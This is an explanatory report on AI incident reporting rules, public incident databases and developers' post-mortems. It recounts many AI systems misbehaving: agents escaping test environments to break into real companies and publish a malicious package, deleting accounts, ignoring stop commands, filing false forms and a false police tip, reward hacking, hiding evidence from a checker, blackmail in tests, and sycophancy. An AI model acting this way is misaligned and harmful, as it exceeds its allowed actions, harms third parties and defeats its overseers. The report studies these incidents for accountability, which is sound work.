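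According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. This preserves what a signatory has gathered about an incident, but not necessarily transcripts it deleted before anyone noticed a problem.

Article 73 applies instead to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. These providers often build their products on someone else's model. They must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

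The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can do this without knowing what in the system was responsible. If a hiring tool rejects every applicant over 50, the rejections are enough to establish the link.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The American state laws have no equivalent rule. The rule would be valuable for AI models because retraining a faulty model and discarding the old weights would destroy the main evidence.

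The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the duty's starting date. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 has little to apply to without them.

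### Models that nobody has released

OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. The AI Act may not apply to such a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by Küsters for the German think tank cep, concludes from this exemption that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules.

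Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. They also note that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office.

The Act's text offers some support for applying it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the breach, and if it was already on the market, OpenAI had duties as its provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat all development after a model's main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, so the research model might be covered if it shared a pretraining run with a released one. Article 2(8)'s exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", though that phrase describes planned trials and would have to be stretched to include a test that reached the real world by accident.

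The AI Office has sent formal requests for information without waiting for lawyers to agree. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received them after the office judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily to be insufficient. Constantin relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in October that the office had sent such requests, but did not name the companies. The requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

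The Act lets the Commission demand information from providers and, in some circumstances, obtain access to a model to evaluate it. These powers could produce better explanations than the reporting duty does. The Commission could ask which training tasks rewarded an escape, for example, and fine a provider that gave a misleading answer. But it can use the powers only on providers of models that the Act covers, so the dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models affects the powers too.

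Two other OpenAI incidents suggest that companies are unsure when to report. The company filed an EU report after its agents took over a German wiki, though nobody had demonstrated measurable harm and it was unclear which obligation applied. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

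### Federal rules and pending bills

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes existing rules that might apply to particular incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They have to describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but not its cause. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing, with no data breach or effect on investors, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

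The White House task force's October 2026 demand for immediate disclosure was broader, since it applied whether or not investors or personal data were involved, but Congress had enacted no general reporting duty to support it. The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published incident practices that define a "control incident" broadly. These are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

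Congress is considering several proposals. Merken and Scarcella mention one that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that developers are taking precautions against harm. California's legislature passed two further bills in August, AB 1405 and SB 813, which mainly concern outside auditing and verification of AI.

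The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, would create a federal reporting duty for every developer above 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer or loss of control to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, even if no harm resulted. An escape like the one at OpenAI would probably qualify as loss of control, although the bill does not define the term.

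The bill would require as little in a report as the states do: the date, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. It would leave any further requirements to future regulations. The Under Secretary could not issue subpoenas or demand documents to find out more. The bill would also override the states' incident-reporting rules, including New York's power to ask for information after an incident. Congress had not enacted it by mid-September, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

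## What incident databases record about causes

Because the law requires developers to disclose little about causes, outsiders who want to compare failures rely mostly on public databases of AI incidents. The four main databases hold thousands of entries, but none systematically records the developer's explanation of what went wrong. When a database lists a cause, a person or a program has usually inferred it from news reports.

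### Four public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the largest incident databases. Sean McGregor started it hoping to do for AI what shared accident records had done for aviation. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report. Editors review the submissions and group those about the same event into one incident, which may be an alleged harm or a near miss. The database held 1,597 incidents on July 27, 2026. The basic record describes the event and names the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. A cause appears only if somebody has added labels from one of several optional classification schemes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

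AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also draws mainly on news and trade media and accepts submissions from the public. It listed hundreds of incidents by early 2025. It counts only events that become public, which excludes any failure a developer keeps to itself, however serious.

Software compiles the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from news articles, and an AI model writes the summaries. The monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. An entry can give the country, industry, people affected, type of harm, the system's task and an AI-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. Entries have no field for the cause. The monitor is much larger than the AIID, partly because it counts more kinds of event. Nine of its 17 newest entries in early December were hazards, and seven of those were warnings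 or forecasts, including one by Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents that others have reported. Its "causal taxonomy" records whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. The tracker would probably classify both the agent that deleted the retailer's database and a chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of medicine as AI systems acting unintentionally after release. These labels help to separate accidents from misuse, but they don't identify anything in a model or its training that a developer could fix.

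The OECD has also proposed a common form for reporting incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it includes questions about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has room to describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. A developer could answer these questions, but a program usually couldn't find the answers in news stories, which may be why the OECD's own monitor doesn't record causes.

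### Entries on language models

A blog post by the AIID's editor lists the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 (Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*). In one, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta despite commands to stop. In another, an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. A third entry describes the legal research assistant CoCounsel inventing quotations in a court case.

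These titles give the sequence of events, hedged with "reportedly" and "allegedly". To prevent a repeat of the OpenClaw case, an engineer would need to know whether the surrounding software failed to pass on the commands or the model received them and carried on. The first fault is in the operating conditions, and the second probably comes from training.

The OECD's AI-written paragraphs can look like causal explanations when they are repeating plaintiffs' claims. On December 1, 2026, the monitor added a lawsuit in which New Mexico accuses Elon Musk and his company xAI of letting the chatbot Grok generate sexual images of children. The entry's summary correctly presents the missing safeguards and ignored warnings as allegations, but the paragraph below it presents both as fact and as direct causes of the harm.

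Of the 148 new AIID incidents, 64 fall under scams, political influence operations or synthetic sexual imagery. In most of these, somebody successfully used an AI tool to make what they wanted. A law requiring mechanistic incident reports would reveal little about such cases, except perhaps why the tool didn't refuse.

### Causes inferred by outsiders

The AIID's most ambitious attempt to record causes is a scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022). Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, so they ask experts to start with what is easier to establish. The AI system's goal, such as recognising faces, is nearly always known, and its method, such as a particular type of neural network, is often knowable. The experts use these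 to infer a likely technical failure, and they mark each label as "known" or "potential".

One possible label is distributional bias, which roughly means that the training data represented some groups or situations poorly. That would be a training cause, so this scheme is meant to record more than the MIT tracker does. But the label is usually based on an expert's general knowledge of similar systems. The approach also works less well for language models, because nearly all of them use similar methods, so knowing the method does little to narrow down what went wrong. Experts don't seem to have used the approach much either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the database as it stood in March 2025 and reported that no incident had expert labels for possible technical failures.

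Language models could do this work faster. In a four-week course project, *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) had language models read incident reports and suggest causes that could go into a fault tree. Mylius proposed the method for gathering causal data from large numbers of past incidents, provided users keep its shortcomings in mind. A model can list the usual causes of a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match, but the main difficulty is choosing between them, because a news article rarely contains the necessary evidence. Applied to thousands of articles, the method might mostly show which causes the model tends to suggest for each type of incident.

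Better inference can't make up for missing evidence. Richards and colleagues cite several critics, including Turri and Dzombak (2023), who object that media reports contain too little detail about the systems for other developers to avoid the same mistakes. Ezell and colleagues add that the databases depend on public information and voluntary contributions, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history.

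Public sources can support a detailed causal analysis when an official investigator has already examined the incident. Richards and colleagues point to a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, some technological and others organisational or cultural. He could draw on regulators' published reports, which don't exist for most incidents in the AIID.

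### Developers' responses

Since December 2022, the AIID has invited developers to explain incidents through "incident responses", an idea that Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, took from the computer security industry. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, a response comes from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system and typically covers what happened, why, and what the organisation has done about it.

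The database has a low standard for what counts as explaining why an incident happened. One of its examples concerns a Knightscope security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre in 2016. The company's response is described in the database as giving its view of what happened and why. But the excerpt reproduced there is about the robots' 25,000 miles without a reported incident and their nearly 30 sensors, and doesn't explain why those sensors failed to prevent the collision.

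Richards and colleagues checked how the scheme had worked in practice, using data on 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, on 48 incidents, as responses, but 97% of these didn't meet the database's definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others were statements that journalists or regulators had obtained from a company, which often blamed a user or a third party. For example, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

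Only five were official responses volunteered by a developer or deployer. They included Knightscope's report and Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. The companies said they intended to learn from these failures, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the responses about what the companies had learned or would do differently.

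Responses were no more common when the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, and so had all the relevant information. These cases made up about 45% of all incidents, but only 33% of those with a tagged response. With 48 incidents, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that being able to explain a failure isn't enough to make a company do so.

The study predates the long technical accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, so it doesn't describe how those companies behave now. Even for older incidents, a missing tag might only mean that no editor had found the company's statement. The databases can show that someone alleged a failure and, sometimes, that the company answered in public, but not whether the developer knows the cause or whether any explanation it has given is correct.

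### Securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about events that matter to the business, so their filings might fill some of these gaps. In the most direct test so far, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026. They kept the 307 they could confidently match to a US-listed company that had developed or deployed the system, or was otherwise directly associated with it. These incidents involved 21 companies, including Alphabet (86 incidents), Meta (81), Tesla (36) and Microsoft (35).

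For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and reports of major events from the following 12 months, and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
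| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies seem to have included most of the seven incidents in their filings because of the financial or legal consequences. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The sample also included 57 errors by generative AI, such as chatbots, but the filings disclosed none of these errors and no legal consequences from them.

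The exact split between the first two rows is uncertain because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the second row. On review, the researchers moved one of them to the first row, which would bring that row's total to five. The overall rarity of disclosures is better established. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents in full and found no disclosures that their search had missed.

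Chincholikar and Chawla measured whether companies identified incidents, not whether they explained them. But a company could hardly explain an incident's cause in a filing that mentioned neither the incident nor its legal consequences, so companies could have explained the causes of at most seven of the 307 incidents in these filings. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean anyone broke the law, since many incidents may have been too small to matter to investors. They also had to exclude 243 incidents involving private companies, so little can be concluded from the result about frontier developers that weren't publicly traded.

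*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though these mentions were often generic. Chincholikar and Chawla's results suggest that such language is a poor guide to actual failures. Of the 278 incidents with only general language, just 84 had language that matched both the technology and the harm.

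### Missing incidents and missing totals

Journalists tend to cover surprising or controversial incidents, and only a small fraction of the incidents they report reaches the AIID, almost always through articles in English. The editors' interests also affect which incidents are included. The latest batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

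Developers may never learn of some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have difficulty observing what happens after release. They add that no standards exist for incident reports or for analysing incidents afterwards, which makes accounts from different companies hard to compare.

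Even a complete list of failures wouldn't give a failure rate, because the databases don't record how much people use each system. Suppose a database lists 20 failures of one chatbot and five of another. If the first had two billion conversations and the second 100 million, the second would have the higher reported rate, at 50 failures per billion conversations compared with 10. On its incident monitor, the OECD shows incidents as a percentage of all AI news and notes that this share has fallen. But the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices.

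The missing totals also make it hard to find causes. If eight out of ten reported cases of a chatbot encouraging delusions involved very long conversations, length might seem to be a contributing factor. To check, researchers would need to know how many long conversations ended without trouble. Developers have that information for their own services, but public databases contain only the failures.

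### METR's collection of agent incidents

METR, the independent evaluator, had much better access for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information. METR's accompanying incident list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, describes 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions.

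However, only two of these cases came from the companies' private records, and the companies shared those with METR in confidence. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. The remaining 18 occurred in METR's own tests of the models that companies had shared.

METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 cases. These scores measure severity rather than cause, and METR notes that public material on an incident often contains very little information.

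METR had the transcripts of its own tests and published them. A transcript can reveal operating conditions and the model's stated reasons, which news reports usually omit. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) recounts a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, for a task, but found that its account had no credit. It reasoned that the scoring program checked only the output, and used a free model it found online instead. Investigators could test whether the empty account or the belief about scoring caused this by adding credit, or by telling the model that the scorer also checks the method, and seeing whether it still breaks the instruction.

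The most mechanistic evidence that 80,000 Hours describes came from the developer Anthropic's own publication, which examined a model's activations in a case where the model tricked an automated checker and arranged for the evidence to delete itself. Patterns that Anthropic associates with strategic manipulation became active during the deletion. This supports the view that the model was hiding something, but without a test that suppresses the patterns, it doesn't show that they caused the deletion.

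METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that METR also considered the incentives that companies' training creates. 80,000 Hours attributes the cheating to reward hacking that went unnoticed in training. This is a plausible cause of many of the 44 incidents, but establishing it for any one of them would require evidence from that model's training.

Unlike the public databases, METR's tests can produce rates, because METR knows how many times it ran each one. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when the task was made hard enough. That rate is for an unusually difficult task, not everyday use. The 44 incidents are not a representative sample either, because METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and listed only those it considered most interesting.

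METR cautions that there may be much worse incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report. No agent in the 44 listed incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs. This is only partly reassuring, because an incident in which an agent had done so would have been much less likely to end up on the list.

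## The explanations companies publish after failures

After a failure, usually only the developer has the transcripts and training records, so outsiders depend on its account to learn the cause. The table below lists seven such accounts from 2025 and 2026 and gives, for each, the deepest of the four levels of explanation at which the company named a cause.

| Failure | Account | Cause the company named | Deepest level |
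|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattered its users | OpenAI, May 2025 | New reward signals weakened the main one | Training cause, with no published test |
| Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | xAI, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to the system prompt | Operating conditions |
| Grok praised Hitler | xAI, July 2025 | A code update that restored old instructions | Operating conditions |
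| Claude's answers got worse | Anthropic, September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Operating conditions |
| Claude models broke into real organisations' systems | Anthropic, July 2026 | An open internet connection, which the models took for part of a simulation | Operating conditions |
| The same break-ins | Anthropic, September 2026 | Biased reasoning and recklessness, with too little training against them | Training cause, partly tested |
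| Claude models submitted real forms | Anthropic, October 2026 | Live web access, and "persistence" when a task was blocked | Operating conditions |

### Rewards at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

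OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in an April 29 statement that a user copied into the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The programmer Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer one OpenAI published on May 2 to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

In its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to training. The company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

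Suppose, in an invented example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the candid answer. If the two signals count equally, the candid answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no measurements to support it. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, which confirmed that the update was responsible but didn't show which part of it was. To find out, OpenAI could have trained several copies of the update, each without one of the changes, and measured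 how much each copy flattered people.

OpenAI was more definite about why it had released the update. The new version did well in automated tests and a small group of users liked it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Those changes would be useful even if the theory about thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is wrong.

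### Prompts at xAI

xAI blamed Grok's instructions for both of its failures. In May 2025 the chatbot answered unrelated posts on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI put this down to an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It promised to publish the prompt, to review any change to it and to monitor the bot around the clock. It did not name the person who had made the change or give a motive.

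In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and explained that a code update had put outdated instructions back into the bot's prompt for 16 hours. Its engineers had experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible, including instructions not to be afraid to offend the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI removed the old code. Experimenting with the prompt is the right kind of test for a cause, though xAI published no failure rates from it.

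xAI also stressed that the update was independent of the language model underneath. That is true of the update, but not of the behaviour. The lines that xAI identified didn't mention Hitler, and a model that had learned never to praise him would presumably have been offensive in some other way. The instructions and the model's disposition were probably both necessary, like two faults joined by an AND gate, and xAI explained only the instructions.

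Some companies describe a cause so loosely that readers can't tell whether it lies in the model or in the software around it. In February 2024 Google's image generator, Gemini, drew people of colour as German soldiers of the Nazi era. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google's tuning of Gemini to show a range of people had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. "Tuning" could mean further training of the model or instructions that Google's software added to each request.

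### Server faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's account of a failure in 2025 also covered only the operating conditions, but there was probably no deeper cause to find. Claude's answers had become worse in August and early September, and some users suspected Anthropic of degrading the model to save money when demand was high. In a post-mortem quoted by Willison, Anthropic denied this and attributed the complaints to "infrastructure bugs alone".

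Anthropic traced Claude's performance problems to three infrastructure bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Another put odd characters or broken code into some outputs. The third was a compiler fault in the step that shortlists the most probable tokens, so the servers chose poor ones too often. The symptoms varied between platforms and models, which made the bugs hard to diagnose, and Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice them, according to The Decoder.

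According to FAUN.dev's timeline, engineers corrected the faults one by one between September 2 and September 18. They fixed the routing and undid changes to the server software without retraining a model, which is good evidence that the weights were not at fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic also changed its internal processes to prevent similar disruptions.

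In April 2026, the company similarly blamed engineering missteps for a decline in its programming agent, Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026).

### Anthropic's first account of the break-ins

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic started searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. It found three incidents the next day and published its account a week after the search began. All three occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

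Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the incident that now worries Anthropic most. In the exercise, it read instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Registering required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so the model tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

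Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive of four runs, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

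In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents on the open internet connection, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It also said nobody had checked the connections beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make models behave as their developers intend. In response, it stopped its cybersecurity tests and planned closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside firms.

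The open connection was a cause, and nobody has disputed it. Other parts of the account were weaker. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, its newest, had stopped by itself, though it cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When it later reran the model from the moment of that decision, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

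Anthropic had also suggested that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Later reruns of Mythos 5 cast some doubt on this. A reminder about scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. These reruns began when the model was already close to doing harm, so a clear prompt at the outset might have worked better, but it would have had to keep working for many hours.

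The search of about 141,000 transcripts was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to do it, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missing runs contained the fourth incident, from January, although the July account had dated the earliest incidents to April.

In that fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software made the command fail. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times without success, and it also broke into a stranger's computer and read one person's private information.

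This suggests an operating condition that Anthropic had not listed in July, the lack of a working way for the models to quit. Anthropic tested the idea on the research model by adding a command that would end the task without penalty. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. A working exit is easy to provide, but Anthropic learned how much it mattered only by investigating further.

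### The second account

Anthropic revised its explanation in stages. On August 31, it still blamed poor operational security but added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, it withdrew its July explanation and renamed the faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

These names describe patterns in the models' behaviour, so Anthropic also searched for what in training had produced the biased reasoning. Its clearest finding concerned a decision its staff made when training two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included a few environments with impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only by accepting that it couldn't finish. Anthropic left these environments out of the other version's training because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them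 much more usable, and the company released it.

Anthropic now considers leaving out these training environments a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Comparing the two versions can't establish this, because the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. That penalty might make a model less likely to check whether a target is in scope. Anthropic's later experiment is better evidence, because adding more environments of this type reduced biased reasoning in simulations.

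The company also investigated whether Mythos 5 had learned its most common excuse from practice websites. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website was simulated. In one example, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The website was in fact simulated, but a model that has learned this excuse could also use it on a real one. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, which counts against this explanation, and Anthropic concluded that its rewards were not obviously encouraging the behaviour.

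Anthropic still could not explain why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5, and an examination of the models' activations gave only weak evidence. The company added a pre-release test that resembles the incidents, with a faulty exercise that can't be solved within its limits, and is expanding its models' training on when to stop. The day after publication, it corrected two details. PyPI had removed the package in under an hour, rather than about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several.

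### Visa applications and a false tip

The October account covers less serious behaviour in a different setting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Most were therefore filed after the company had disclosed the break-ins. Its immediate response to the break-ins had concentrated on cybersecurity tests rather than tasks such as filling in forms.

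The broken practice form and the live web connection explain how the models reached a real form. Anthropic calls what they did next "persistence", a term that fits the visa forms better than the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In that tip, the model invented a sighting of someone "matching the description" and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

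In the same report, Anthropic said its models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a browsing tool. The company described the effects as minimal. Because it left out names and some details, outsiders have little evidence for checking its explanation.

Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That should prevent more false applications from those tests, but it wouldn't change what a model does when a customer gives it a browser and the page it needs fails to load.

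The September findings suggest a possible cause here too. A practice form that won't load is an impossible task, and Anthropic had left tasks of that kind out of Mythos 5's training. Investigators could test this by training two copies of a model, one with such tasks and one without, then giving both a broken practice form and counting how often each looks for the real form.

### Why accounts stop at the operating conditions

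In all seven cases, the company could describe what happened and identify something it could fix in the system around the model. Explanations that attributed the failure to training were less common. OpenAI gave one in 2025 without publishing a test of it, and Anthropic tested one only after its first account of the break-ins had failed. Neither company established a mechanism inside the model that caused the failure.

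Anthropic also now believes that Claude's use of blackmail in tests came originally from internet text in its training data that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The most direct test of this explanation would be to pretrain a model without such text, which would be very expensive.

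A company's explanation may stop at the operating conditions because they were the whole cause or because nobody looked further. A successful fix doesn't always show which. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, and removing a few lines from the prompt ended Grok's praise of Hitler, but both fixes remove the circumstances that led to the behaviour without changing the model. After the server bugs were fixed, by contrast, people asked Claude the same kinds of question as before and got normal answers, which suggests the bugs were the whole cause.

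Companies could therefore justify a shallow explanation by correcting the suspected condition, giving the model another opportunity to misbehave, and reporting what it did. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 came close to checking Anthropic's July account in this way. As Anthropic notes, the institute had given the model internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. In some runs, the model still went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on August 4, five days after Anthropic's first account.

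Anthropic's July account was shallow because the company hadn't yet looked deeper. It has since said that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly limited the analysis. The public evidence doesn't show whether xAI's account of Grok's failure was shallow for the same reason. xAI tested the prompt, but published nothing about whether its training had made the model unusually willing to follow such instructions. It could have checked by giving the same prompt to earlier versions of Grok and comparing their answers.

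### Which failures companies explain

These accounts are a self-selected sample, because each company chose which failures to explain and how much to publish. Users had already noticed the problems with ChatGPT, Grok and the Claude servers, so saying nothing would have hurt the companies. Anthropic said in its post-mortem on the server bugs that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure.

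The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic found them because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Other companies may have similar transcripts that nobody has searched, or may have searched them and published nothing.

The selection probably affects which causes become public. A company has more reason to publish once it has found and fixed a fault, so failures without a known cause are likely to be underrepresented. Companies may also find it easier to admit to an unauthorised edit or a misunderstanding with a contractor than to a flaw in training that could affect every customer. If so, operating conditions would dominate the published accounts even if training caused failures just as often. Four of the seven accounts come from Anthropic, perhaps only because it searches harder and publishes more.

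## Two investigations of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented AI incident so far. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on it, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation. OpenAI could examine its own training records, while the outside team worked mainly from transcripts and messages.

### What happened

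OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but let them all install software from one internal package store.

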